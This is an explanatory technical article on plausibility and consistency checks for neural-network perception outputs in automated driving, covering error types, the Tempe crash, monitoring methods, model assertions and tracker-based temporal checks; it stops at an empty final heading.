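# Plausibility and consistency checks on neural network perception outputs

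## What perception networks report and how they go wrong

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings: which objects are there, where they are and how they move. Cars, trains, drones and robots use these networks because nobody has managed to write rules by hand for distinguishing a pedestrian from a lamp post in an image. The networks work well most of the time, but they often assign high confidence to their wrong outputs. Plausibility and consistency checks are one way to detect these errors. A plausibility check tests an output against prior knowledge of the world, such as how fast a person can run. A consistency check tests it against another output, such as the previous one or one from a different sensor. Both checks need a definite output to test, which in most driving systems is a list of objects.

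### One pedestrian, from sensor to planner

Suppose a car drives at 12 m/s (43 km/h) along a straight street. A pedestrian 30 m ahead and 4 m to the right of the car's path walks towards that path at 1.4 m/s.

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical set of sensors, used to record a public dataset of driving scenes in Boston and Singapore: six cameras taking 12 images a second, five radars with a range of up to 250 m, and a lidar, a spinning laser scanner that measures distances up to 70 m to within about 2 cm. The lidar gets a few dozen points from the pedestrian, the camera a patch of pixels and the radar perhaps one echo, none of them labelled "pedestrian". The radar also measures speed, but only along the line of sight, so it measures about 0.2 m/s for somebody crossing at nearly a right angle.

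The detector, which is the perception network proper, takes one frame of data and outputs boxes, each with a class label, a position, a size, a heading and a score. According to the *Perception component reference implementation design* for Autoware, an open-source driving system, the default lidar detector keeps a box only if its score is at least 0.35, while one of the camera detectors uses a cut-off of 0.2. Boxes that score below the cut-off never reach the rest of the system.

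Next, the tracker links detections of the same object over successive frames into a track, gives the track a number and estimates a velocity. In the *Object* message format of ROS, a common software framework for robots, a detected object has a valid position and shape, and only a tracked one should also have a valid velocity and acceleration. Autoware's tracker also does the sensor fusion, merging up to twelve lists from different detectors into one that it publishes ten times a second. If one detector misses the pedestrian for a moment, the track continues. A prediction module then extends each track into the future and passes the result to the planner.

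The invented but realistic values below show how the pedestrian's entry changes. Positions are in metres ahead of the car and metres to the left of its path, so a negative sideways value means the pedestrian is to the right.

| Stage | Class (score) | Position | Velocity | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector | pedestrian (0.71) | 30.1, −4.1 | none yet | box 0.6 × 0.7 × 1.7 m |
| Camera detector | pedestrian (0.64) | 31.8, −4.3 | none yet | box 0.7 × 0.7 × 1.8 m |
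| Radar | unknown (0.55) | 29.8, −3.6 | 0.2 m/s along the line of sight | existence probability 60% |
| Tracker with sensor fusion | pedestrian (0.93) | 30.0, −4.0 | 1.4 m/s to the left | track 17 |
| Prediction, sent to the planner | pedestrian (0.93) | 30.0, −2.6 after 1 s; 30.0, −1.2 after 2 s; 30.0, 0.2 after 3 s | 1.4 m/s to the left | track 17 |

The car needs 2.5 seconds to cover 30 m, and by then the pedestrian will be half a metre from the middle of the car's path, so the planner brakes. At a gentle 3 m/s², the car stops after 24 m, with 6 m to spare.

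Some newer systems train a single network from sensor data to steering commands. Such a network need not produce an object list, but software can check a pedestrian's reported speed only if some part of the system reports one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still outputs objects and road elements in structured form, partly so that software can validate them while the car is driving. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warned that even the best models still hallucinate and that rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems adds risk, though Waymo is not a neutral judge of its competitors.

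### The kinds of error

An entry in the list can be wrong about whether an object exists, its state (position, size, heading, velocity) or its class. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) starts from this division.

A missed object is a real object that the network does not report. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, the planner keeps the car at 12 m/s. A ghost object is a reported object that does not exist. It can make the car brake hard when the road ahead is clear and another driver is close behind.

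Errors in an object's reported state can do as much harm as missing the object. If the network reports the pedestrian 2 m too far to the right but gets everything else correct, the prediction puts her 2.5 m from the middle of the car's path when the car arrives. That is clear of the car's side, so the planner has no reason to brake. If the network gets a lorry's size wrong by leaving out the trailer, the car may change lanes into the trailer. Heading errors are often complete reversals, because a box fits a car equally well both ways round. The format in ROS's *TrackedObjectKinematics* has a flag for a heading that could point to the front or the back. If a car is waiting to pull out of a driveway and the network reverses its heading, its predicted path leads away from the road.

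Velocity deserves separate attention, because it can be badly wrong while the position looks fine. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) put detectors trained on nuScenes into simulated traffic with emergency vehicles, where queues stop and start and one vehicle comes through fast. The average position error stayed at about 0.55 m. The average velocity error was above 3.1 m/s, which over 2.5 seconds puts a predicted position almost 8 m off. A car that follows another on the strength of such a number may start braking much too late. (The good position figure flatters the detectors somewhat. Under the nuScenes rules it covers only reports within 2 m of a real object, so it could not have exceeded 2 m.)

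A wrong class causes harm mostly by making the predicted motion wrong. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a vehicle, the prediction module predicts that she will move along the lane instead of across it.

Two further errors, late detection and swapped identities, show up only over time. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) treats 10 frames a second as a realistic rate for a perception module. At 12 m/s, the car travels 1.2 m per frame. If the pedestrian enters the list ten frames late, 18 m remain and the car has to brake at 4 m/s². If the delay is twenty frames, 6 m remain and stopping would take 12 m/s², more than tyres can deliver even on a good dry road. Identities can be swapped when two people pass each other on the pavement and the tracker exchanges their track numbers. It then assigns the motion of the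 person who is walking on to the one who has stopped at the kerb, and the car brakes for the wrong person or for neither.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how such errors combine. An Uber test car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system detected her throughout the last 5.6 seconds before impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, using radar data. Using lidar data, it then classified her as an unknown object, switched several times between vehicle and unknown object, and then changed to bicycle, unknown object and bicycle again. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her tracking history. It therefore predicted that she would stand still or, whenever a class lasted long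 enough, that she would travel along the lane next to the car's. It did not predict that her path would be fully in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the car did not brake at once, because Uber had built in a one-second pause before emergency braking. The company was concerned that the system would react violently to hazards that did not exist, and this precaution delayed the response to a real one. The NTSB also faulted the operator, who was looking at her phone, and the company's safety management, so perception was one cause among several.

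### Counting errors when the truth is known

Engineers can count errors afterwards by comparing the list with ground truth, the true state of the scene. For nuScenes, human annotators drew a box around every object twice per second of recording. A program pairs each reported box with a real object of the same class if their centres are close enough on the ground, using thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Caesar and colleagues chose distance over the more usual measure of box overlap because a pedestrian's box is so small that a slight shift leaves no overlap.

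Reports that find a partner are true positives (TP), reports without one are ghosts or false positives (FP), and real objects without one are missed, the false negatives (FN). Two ratios follow:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reports that are right, recall the share of real objects that the network reports. Both depend on the score cut-off. Take a made-up test with 200 real pedestrians:

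| Score cut-off | Correct reports | Ghosts | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 140 | 5 | 60 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 0.35 | 170 | 20 | 30 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 184 | 46 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Lowering the confidence cut-off makes a detector miss fewer pedestrians but report more that are not there, and no setting eliminates both errors. Benchmarks therefore evaluate detectors at all cut-offs and report the average precision, which is roughly the area under the precision-recall curve.

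These figures need careful interpretation. Under a 2 m rule, a pedestrian reported 2.1 m from her true position counts as one miss plus one ghost, although the planner might well have braked for her. For this reason, Hoss and colleagues call the border between errors of state and errors of existence fuzzy. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), which summarizes the nuScenes rules, the evaluation leaves out objects from which neither lidar nor radar received any return, so failing to detect a person completely hidden from both does not lower recall. A missed parked car far off to the side also counts as much as a missed pedestrian directly ahead of the vehicle. Hoss and colleagues point to an alternative measure that scores errors by how much they change a planner's output. Using it would significantly change the ranking of entries in the nuScenes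 detection challenge.

### Silent failure

On the road, no annotator supplies the correct labels to compare with the network's output. Cheng and colleagues see this as the main difference between perception monitoring and ordinary runtime verification, in which a program reads the state of a system and checks whether it satisfies a rule. A perception monitor cannot look up whether there is a pedestrian, because that is what the network was supposed to determine. It can only infer an error from indirect signs: another sensor disagrees, the output breaks a physical law, the output does not fit the previous frames, or something unusual happens inside the network.

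The score that comes with each box seems to offer a shortcut, since a network that is unsure could simply give a low one. In classifiers the score usually comes from the softmax function, which turns the network's raw values x₁, x₂, … for the possible classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

score of class i = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

A network's softmax scores always sum to 1, even if the right answer is "none of these". Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of the pictures, a network gave some digit a score between 0.95 and 1. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, conclude that raw scores are no basis for detecting failures, because softmax normalises numbers and was not designed to yield meaningful probabilities.

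A missed object is worse, because there may be no box and therefore no score. The planner then receives the same list as it would on an empty road. A wrong output with no error signal is a silent failure. The Tempe car also failed silently, though in a different way. Its system reported no sensor or system failure during the whole trip.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, ran CenterPoint, a standard lidar detector, on 6,019 nuScenes frames and checked the corridor that matters most, up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. The detector silently missed at least one road user there in 918 frames, or 15.25%. A complete car would have a different miss rate, since the test used no tracker or second sensor and counted a detection more than 3 m off as a miss.

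Yatbaz and colleagues also tested whether a low value for the detector's highest score in a frame could warn that it had missed an object. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the frame with the miss had the lower score 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. The likely reason is that misses happen in crowded scenes, which nearly always contain some object that the detector scores very highly.

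### Where output checks fit in

A runtime monitor is software that checks a network during operation. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a survey by Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), groups these monitors by whether they examine the network's inputs, its internal activations (the values its hidden layers compute) or its outputs. The survey finds that no single monitor covers all the risks.

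Input monitors compare incoming data with the training data. They are good at spotting a defective camera or water drops on the lens, but they do not examine the network, which can also fail on an ordinary image. Activation monitors do examine the network, but according to the survey they often need a lot of computing power. *TRIM* suggests that they can need less. Its monitor condenses the activations into a few statistics, and the final step takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Telling good frames from bad is harder. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, the best version also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without a missed object.

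Output monitors don't need access to the network's internals, so they also work on a detector bought from a supplier. They include plausibility and consistency checks as well as methods that rely on the network's own confidence. Schotschneider and colleagues criticize output monitoring because networks tend to be confidently wrong in unfamiliar scenes. This is a serious objection to confidence-based methods, but a much weaker one to checks that don't use the confidence score, such as a test of whether a pedestrian has just moved 10 m in a tenth of a second. However, most of the sixteen monitoring methods in the survey's overview are meant to catch unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, and only one is listed as capturing missed objects.

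## What a plausibility check is and what a failed check proves

Nobody can run at 20 m/s. If the object list contains a pedestrian moving at that speed, the speed or the class is wrong, or the object does not exist. A few lines of code can detect such an error without ground truth.

### Definition and inference

Let y be the output under test and e whatever else the system has to go on, such as earlier outputs, other sensors, a map or physical limits. A check is a function k that tests a condition C:

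k(y, e) = 1 (the check fires) if y and e violate C

k(y, e) = 0 otherwise

C must be a necessary condition of correctness, so every correct output satisfies it. For pedestrians, C could be "the speed is at most 13 m/s", since the fastest sprinters peak at about 12.4 m/s. C need not be sufficient and rarely is, because a condition that only correct outputs satisfied would amount to a second, perfect perception system.

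When a check fires, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Correct outputs satisfy C.
2. This output violates C.
3. So this output is wrong.

The argument is valid, so any doubt about the conclusion must come from the rule in line 1 or the reading in line 2. Even when the conclusion is certain, it doesn't show which part of the entry is wrong or what the right value would be.

### When the rule is false

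A limit of 13 m/s catches few errors. If the network reports a walking pedestrian at 6 m/s, the entry passes. A limit of 4 m/s would catch this error, but it would also flag many joggers. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) describes the same trade-off for cars that broadcast their position and speed to each other by radio. A receiver's maximum accepted speed must be high enough to allow for drivers who really are speeding but low enough to expose false messages, and an attacker can always report a speed just below it.

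Some plausibility rules almost always hold but fail in an emergency. Van der Heijden and Kargl (2014), in *Open issues in differentiating misbehavior and anomalies for VANETs*, point out that real accidents can trigger the checks on radio messages between vehicles. For example, a check might reject any reported deceleration above 12 m/s² because tyres cannot brake a car harder than that. A car that hits a wall at 14 m/s stops in about a tenth of a second, at roughly 140 m/s², so the check would reject a true report of the crash.

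Rehm and Otterbein (2005) worked through a case at Bosch in *A Unified Approach Towards Fault Detection of Vehicle Lateral Dynamics Sensors*. Stability control brakes individual wheels when a car departs from the path the driver is steering. It relies on sensors for the steering angle, the sideways acceleration a and the yaw rate ω, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. In a steady curve on a flat road, a equals the speed v times ω. Monitoring software can therefore compute a − vω and treat a large value as a sensor fault.

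On a banked curve, the acceleration sensor tilts with the car and picks up part of gravity. At 20 m/s, on a curve with a radius of 200 m and a bank of 5°, it reads 1.14 m/s², while the check's calculation gives 1.99 m/s². The check can therefore fail even though both sensors are working properly. Ordinary drivers seldom encounter steeply banked curves, but motoring journalists often drive them on mountain passes and proving grounds, so carmakers could not tolerate these false alarms and added an elaborate system of exceptions to handle them.

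Rehm and Otterbein looked for a better rule instead and derived this one:

steering wheel angle = i · l · (ω / v + a / v_c²)

Here i is the steering ratio, l the distance between the axles and v_c a constant that depends on the car's mass and tyres. Banking lowers both the acceleration reading and the steering angle the driver needs, and the two effects cancel. A banked curve therefore violates a = vω but satisfies the new equation, while a faulty acceleration or yaw-rate sensor violates both. The new equation also has exceptions, because its derivation assumes steady driving with almost no sideways slip.

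### When the reading is false

A check can fail even when the detector's output is correct, because the check also relies on other components that can be wrong. If the tracker swaps the track numbers of two pedestrians who stand 10 m apart, then at ten frames a second each track implies a speed of 100 m/s, although the detector located both people correctly. Clock errors can also make sensors appear to disagree. If the lidar's clock is a tenth of a second behind the camera's, a car crossing at 15 m/s appears in two places 1.5 m apart.

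### What a pass means

Passing the check does not prove that an output is correct, because many wrong outputs also satisfy C. If the network places a pedestrian 2 m too far to the right, the pedestrian's size and speed are still normal. If the network misses a pedestrian, the output has no entry to test. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that formal specifications for perception usually capture only some of the necessary safety aspects.

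An entry that passes a check may be only slightly more likely to be correct than an unchecked one. Suppose a detector produces 10,000 entries, 200 of them wrong, and a check flags 30 of the wrong entries and 5 of the correct ones. Then 30 of the 35 flagged entries (86%) are wrong, but so are 170 of the 9,965 entries that pass. That is 1.7%, compared with 2% before the check.

The detector's error rate also affects how much an alarm proves. If a better detector makes only 20 errors, and the same check fires on 3 of them and still fires on 5 correct entries, just 38% of the alarms are right. The check is as good as before, but there are fewer errors to detect. The error rate makes no difference to this percentage only if the check never fires on correct outputs.

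### Borders with related methods

Some checks use both prior knowledge and another output. For example, a receiver can compare the distance between a car's last two reported positions with the speed in its messages. This is a consistency check with a prior built in, because it compares outputs with each other. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* classifies it as a plausibility check because a model of motion links the messages, and mostly reserves "consistency" for comparisons between different senders. A mismatch between two positions shows only that at least one of them is wrong or that they belong to different objects, whereas a pedestrian's speed of 20 m/s is wrong by itself.

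An uncertainty estimate differs from a plausibility check. Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, define measurement uncertainty as the statistical inaccuracy of an observation, and plausibility as trust in a hypothesis such as "this object exists". A perception system can report a ghost pedestrian inside a solid wall and still give its position as accurate to 20 cm. Ensembles, in which several networks do the same task, are harder to classify. Ferreira and colleagues describe the level of agreement in an ensemble as a guide to how far to trust a prediction, which resembles an uncertainty estimate. But measuring agreement means comparing outputs, so it is also a consistency check, though a weak one if the networks learned from the same data and make the same mistakes.

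Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input differs from the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from checking that the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, and from detecting that the model is wrong. Their test case is a network that finds the runway during landing. They call unfamiliarity a rough proxy for error at best, because a network can fail on familiar inputs and handle unfamiliar ones correctly.

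An out-of-distribution detector may raise an alarm on an image of an overturned lorry even if the network reports the lorry correctly. A monitor by Chen and colleagues, which both surveys of the field discuss, learns from data how large boxes usually are at each place in the image. It might also raise an alarm on the lorry, because the box has an unusual shape. The monitor is still a plausibility check, because it tests the box and would not react to a strange image with an ordinary box. But its rule only describes what is usual, so its alarms prove less than a violated physical limit.

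### Three levels of check

Engineers checked sensors this way before they had perception networks. Geissler and colleagues adopt a three-level division from Versmold and Saeger's 2006 work on vehicle dynamics sensors.

| Level | What the check compares | In stability control | In an object list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single signal | One value with fixed limits | A yaw rate with the highest that a car can reach | A pedestrian's speed with 13 m/s |
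| Redundancy | Two measurements of the same thing | Two yaw-rate sensors | The lidar's and the camera's boxes for one pedestrian |
| Model-based | Different quantities that a model links | Yaw rate, speed and sideways acceleration | Reported speed and the distance covered since the last frame |

Rehm and Otterbein use a slightly different scheme, taken from a 1997 paper by Isermann: built-in hardware tests, tests of individual signals and tests of the relations between signals. The built-in tests are meant to detect sudden hardware failures. Detecting slowly growing offsets requires models, because a sensor that drifts a little each week stays within its limits for a long time. Duplicate sensors would also reveal a drift, but duplicates are generally too expensive, according to *Modellgestützte Fehlerdiagnose der Sensoren für die Fahrzeug-Querdynamik*, a German thesis on the same sensors.

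Research on messages between vehicles adopted the same terms for a different purpose. A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but a hacked car or one with a broken position sensor can still sign false messages, so receivers have to test the content. *Intrusion detection in VANETs through verification of vehicle movement data* (Bissmeyer, Stresing and Bayarou, 2010) used a plausibility model of movement to identify a single fake vehicle. According to the 2016 survey, consistency checks between senders need little knowledge of traffic but often depend on an honest majority nearby. A car surrounded by several colluding attackers may therefore reject a true message. Plausibility checks do not need a majority, but they are limited by the accuracy of their model.

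Standards now cover message checks. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) specifies how vehicles and roadside stations report suspicious messages to a central authority, and its annexes give examples of individual detectors.

Geissler and colleagues apply all three levels to perception, in a system that merges object lists from roadside sensors. The system runs single-sensor checks first. It runs redundancy checks after matching reports of the same object, and model-based checks on the merged list.

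### Hard rules and graded scores

A hard rule gives only a pass or a fail. This suits physical limits, but when the limit is only a convention, a small difference can change the result. With a limit of 4 m/s, a pedestrian at 3.9 m/s passes and one at 4.1 m/s fails. With a graded score, larger violations make an output more suspect.

Geissler and colleagues grade the existence of each object using Dempster-Shafer theory, a relative of probability theory that separates "no" from "don't know". Let a be the product of the factors that describe whether the sensor is in a position to judge: its general reliability, its field of view and anything blocking the view. Let b be the product of the factors that support or undermine the object itself. Then:

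belief that the object exists = a · b

belief that it does not exist = a · (1 − b)

unknown = 1 − a

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the belief is 0.4 for existence and 0.1 against, and 0.5 remains undecided. The field-of-view factor shrinks gradually as an object moves beyond the sensor's range. For a lidar with a range of 80 m, it is 0.78 if the car's centre is 10 m beyond the range and 0.14 if it is 80 m beyond. This grading helps because a tracker may reasonably continue a track for a moment after a car has left the view, whereas a hard rule would reject every object outside the range. Somebody still has to decide which score is low enough to act on.

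### The model assertions study

Since the 1940s, programmers have put assertions in their code, which are statements such as "this list is never empty" that trigger an alert if they are false. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to machine learning. A model assertion is a function that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, where 0 means the assertion flagged nothing. The scores don't need to be calibrated because the software uses only their order.

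Their first example uses six lines of code to count the lidar boxes that overlap no camera box. As written, it ignores camera boxes that match no lidar box, so it would not detect an object that only the lidar missed. Checks over time take even less work to write. The developer supplies a function that identifies each object, a list of attributes that should stay the same and a minimum duration, and the software generates the assertions.

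The study tested six assertions in four domains: television news, traffic video, driving and heart recordings. For each assertion, the researchers drew 50 alarms at random and checked by hand whether the model had made an error.

| Domain | The assertion fires when | Alarms with a model error |
|---|---|---|
| Television news | a face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 100% |
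| Traffic video | a vehicle vanishes and soon returns | 96% |
| Traffic video | a vehicle appears only briefly | 88% |
| Traffic video, driving | three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Driving | lidar and camera boxes disagree | 98% |
| Heart recordings | the diagnosed rhythm changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |

Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, including helper functions. The 88% and 96% figures count only the alarms in which the network's output was wrong. The remaining alarms in those two rows came from errors in matching objects from frame to frame, and both figures rise to 100% if those errors count too.

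Samples of 50 are small enough that a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 94%, and a score of 88% with anything from about 76% to 94%. The test material also favoured the assertions. The television researchers supplied 50 hours of footage that they knew to be problematic, and the image detector was a 2016 design that scored a mean average precision of only 34.4 out of 100 on the traffic video and 10.6 on the driving data. Most alarms are bound to be right when errors are so common, so the same assertions would probably do worse on a better detector.

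The more lasting result concerns confidence. For the traffic video, Kang and colleagues took the ten most confident errors that each assertion had found and compared their scores with those of all boxes. Some errors lay at the 94th percentile, so the detector was more confident in them than in the great majority of its reports. A monitor that looks for low confidence would have passed them. (A vanished vehicle has no score of its own, so for those errors the researchers averaged the scores of the boxes in the surrounding frames.)

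Kang and colleagues also used the alarms for training. When assertions helped choose which images to label, the detector needed 40% fewer labels to reach a target accuracy on the traffic video than it did with random choice. Training on automatic corrections, such as adding a box where the detector had briefly lost a car, raised its score on that video from 34.4 to 49.9. The researchers did not thoroughly test the assertions in real-time systems.

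All the percentages in the table measure how often an alarm was right, not how many errors raised no alarm. This gap is common in the field. The study counts missed errors only for human labellers, not for networks. A commercial labelling service drew 469 boxes in 1,000 frames of the traffic video and gave 32 of the boxes the wrong class. An assertion that each object keeps its class from frame to frame caught 4 of the 32, or 12.5%. One likely reason it missed the others is that a labeller who calls the same van a lorry in every frame is consistent and so passes the check.

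### What later work did with the idea

Some successors took their rules from written law. Harper and colleagues, according to the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, turn clauses of the official highway code into logical assertions. Others learn the rules from data, as Chen's box-size monitor does. For objects that move periodically, such as parts on a production line, Guérin and colleagues built a monitor that learns how likely a box is to be at a given place at a given time and discards improbable boxes. Learned rules don't have to be written by hand, but they lack the certainty of a physical limit.

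Teams also use assertions outside perception. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of current practice, found that teams test whether the statistics of inputs and predictions match what they know about the domain. Some want more expressive rules that state how a model should behave in a particular scenario. Some people in the study considered a model correct if its predictions matched the expected distribution, for example a base rate of 10%. Passing this check doesn't prove that the model is correct, because it can flag the expected share of cases and still flag the wrong ones.

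Systems without an object list pose a more basic problem, because they provide no speed or class for a rule to mention. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing rules about embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a network encodes a scene. A rule can then refer to how close the current scene is to a known one. The paper acknowledges that closeness between embeddings may not match the distinctions a rule requires. Two scenes could have similar embeddings although only one contains a pedestrian, which would put even the reading in line 2 of the inference in doubt.

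## Checks over time: tracking and stable classification

A perception system can compare its output with what it reported a moment earlier. Between two frames a tenth of a second apart, real objects move only a little and keep their class, so the last few object lists limit what the next one can contain. This comparison can also reveal some missed objects, because if a pedestrian drops out of the list, their earlier track shows where an entry should be.

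### How a tracker decides which detections fit

The tracker does most of the arithmetic for such checks anyway. A typical one goes through these steps in every frame:

1. It predicts each object's position from the last estimated position and velocity. A pedestrian 4.0 m to the right who walks left at 1.4 m/s should be 3.86 m to the right a tenth of a second later.
2. It measures how far each detection lies from each prediction and rules out pairs that are too far apart. This step is called gating.
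3. It matches the remaining detections to tracks, usually by choosing the combination with the smallest total distance. Each detection goes to one track at most.
4. It moves each matched track part of the way from the prediction to the measurement. The more certain the measurement is compared with the prediction, the further the track moves.
5. It starts a tentative track for each leftover detection and reports it only after several more matches. A track without a detection continues on predictions alone for a short time and then ends.

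The gate in step 2 uses a squared normalised distance:

d² = (measured position − predicted position)² / σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the measurement. Suppose the tracker predicts an object at 20.0 m with σ = 0.5 m, and the detector reports it at 22.0 m. Then d² = (2.0 / 0.5)² = 16. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 99% of correct detections have a d² below 6.63, so the tracker rejects this one. The gate reaches 1.29 m to either side of the prediction. (With two coordinates instead of one, the 99% limit is 9.21.)

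The result depends heavily on σ, which grows while a track has no detections. If σ has reached 1.0 m, the same report at 22.0 m gives d² = 4 and passes.

A single rejection is weak evidence of an error, because the gate also rejects 1% of correct detections. A car that tracks 20 objects at ten frames a second makes 200 such tests a second, so about two correct detections fail every second. If a monitor waits for three failures in a row on the same track, false alarms drop to about one every 83 minutes, assuming the failures are independent. Often they aren't, because a pedestrian who suddenly turns round can cause several in a row.

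### Why a slow drift passes

Gating catches jumps, but a gradual error can take the track along with it. Suppose a parked car is really at 20.0 m and the reported position drifts by 0.2 m per frame. A simple tracker assumes that the car is stationary and moves its estimate halfway towards each new report. With σ = 0.5 m and no other noise, the numbers are:

| Frame | Reported position | Predicted position | d² |
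|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 m | 20.00 m | 0.16 |
| 2 | 20.4 m | 20.10 m | 0.36 |
| 3 | 20.6 m | 20.25 m | 0.49 |
| 5 | 21.0 m | 20.61 m | 0.60 |
| 10 | 22.0 m | 21.60 m | 0.64 |

After ten frames the report is 2 m off, the same error that the gate rejected when it came all at once. However long the drift continues, d² never rises above 0.64. With ordinary measurement noise added, about 4% of the reports would fall outside the gate instead of the usual 1%, a difference that is hard to notice within a second or two.

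Averaging the differences over many frames would expose this drift, because the random errors cancel out. In the example, the average fails a 99% test after 13 frames, when the report is already 2.6 m off. But most trackers also estimate velocity, so they would treat the drift as motion at 2 m/s, and the differences would shrink towards zero. A car actually moving at 2 m/s would produce the same reports.

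### Flicker, appearance, disappearance and change of class

Four further checks look at how an object's entry comes, goes and changes.

| Check | It fires when | Likely error | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | an object vanishes for a few frames and returns where the tracker predicted | a brief miss, or a ghost | a passing car hid the object |
| Sudden appearance | a new object starts nearby, in an area the sensors could already see | a ghost, or a late detection | somebody got out of a parked car |
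| Disappearance in open view | a track ends although nothing blocks the view of the predicted position | a missed object | somebody got into a parked car |
| Change of class | one object switches between classes that exclude each other | a wrong class before or after | a cyclist got off and pushed the bicycle |

The flicker check is the best documented. In the traffic video study by Kang and colleagues, 96% of its alarms pointed to a real model error. An alarm about a sudden appearance is harder to use, because the car should ignore a ghost object but brake at once for a real pedestrian detected late. The checks on appearance and disappearance also need a reliable estimate of what the sensors can see. The rule for class changes should allow "unknown" to become "pedestrian", since that often happens as an object gets closer, but should treat the reverse change as suspicious.

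Recent work shows that flicker is still common. In one scene from *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025), a network that looks at single frames misses a pedestrian walking behind roadside plants in two of five frames, and a network that uses earlier frames still misses the pedestrian in one. The paper's add-on, which also uses earlier frames, removes these gaps, though the scene is a selected example.

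*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measures label flicker in drone footage. Between consecutive sampled frames, three methods changed the label of 16% to 29% of pixels. Part of this comes from the drone's movement, which puts a different piece of ground under the same pixel. When the researchers used depth and camera position to compare the same points on the ground for one method, its average flicker over five scenes fell only from 30% to 26%.

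A tracker can hide flicker or make it worse. If it bridges a one-frame gap, a flicker check on its output will miss the gap, so the check should also read the detector's output. If it deletes a track after one missed frame and then requires several matches before reporting the object again, it lengthens the gap. *Albireo* (2026), a system for video detection on small devices, avoids this by keeping a track that recently had high confidence for up to two missed frames. In pilot tests, keeping tracks for five or eight frames lowered accuracy because old boxes stayed in the output.

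### Stabilising a class label

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a traffic sign reader that stores the last five labels and confidence scores for each tracked sign. The system locks the most frequent label once it has enough votes and a high enough average confidence. After that, another label can replace it only if it has enough votes and its average confidence is higher by a set margin. This hysteresis stops the output from switching back and forth between two similar speed limits, but it delays the correction of a wrong label.

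On 50,732 frames of Indian road video, accuracy was 75.3% with this memory and 64.8% without it. But when the researchers added their tracker, memory and filtering rules to a competing system, its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 67.0%, although its precision rose from 58.6% to 67.5%. Accuracy fell partly because the tracker withheld 7.4% of the detections, mostly uncertain ones on tracks it had not yet confirmed.

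Mishra and colleagues also define a flip rate, the share of consecutive observations of a sign in which its label changes. It could serve as a check if software computed it on the raw labels, before stabilisation removes the changes. However, it would not detect consistent errors, since a system that reads every 60 sign as 80 has a flip rate of zero.

### Window length and reaction time

Waiting for more frames reduces false alarms, but the car keeps moving. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use this formula for the stopping distance in metres:

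stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient of the road. The car from the earlier example drives at 43 km/h with a pedestrian 30 m ahead. With a reaction time of 0.9 s, close to the averages that Vassilev and colleagues cite for automated cars in California, and f = 0.75 for dry asphalt, it needs about 21 m to stop. At 43 km/h, the remaining 9 m give the system about seven frames at ten frames a second. A check that requires three bad frames in a row uses two of those seven. On a wet road with f = 0.25, braking alone takes 30 m, so there is no time to wait.

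The delay before an alarm comes from the number of bad frames the rule requires. A longer window adds no delay by itself, because it covers frames that have already arrived, but it may also improve detection only slightly. Yatbaz and colleagues varied the window of their missed-object monitor, which reads a detector's activations at two frames a second. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor ranked them correctly 67.9% of the time with a single frame, 69.4% with two frames and 69.7% with eight, which span 3.5 seconds. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised an alarm on 83% of the frames without a miss when it used one frame, and on 77% when it used eight. Checks on object lists use different evidence and might gain more from a longer window.

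### Writing the rule in temporal logic

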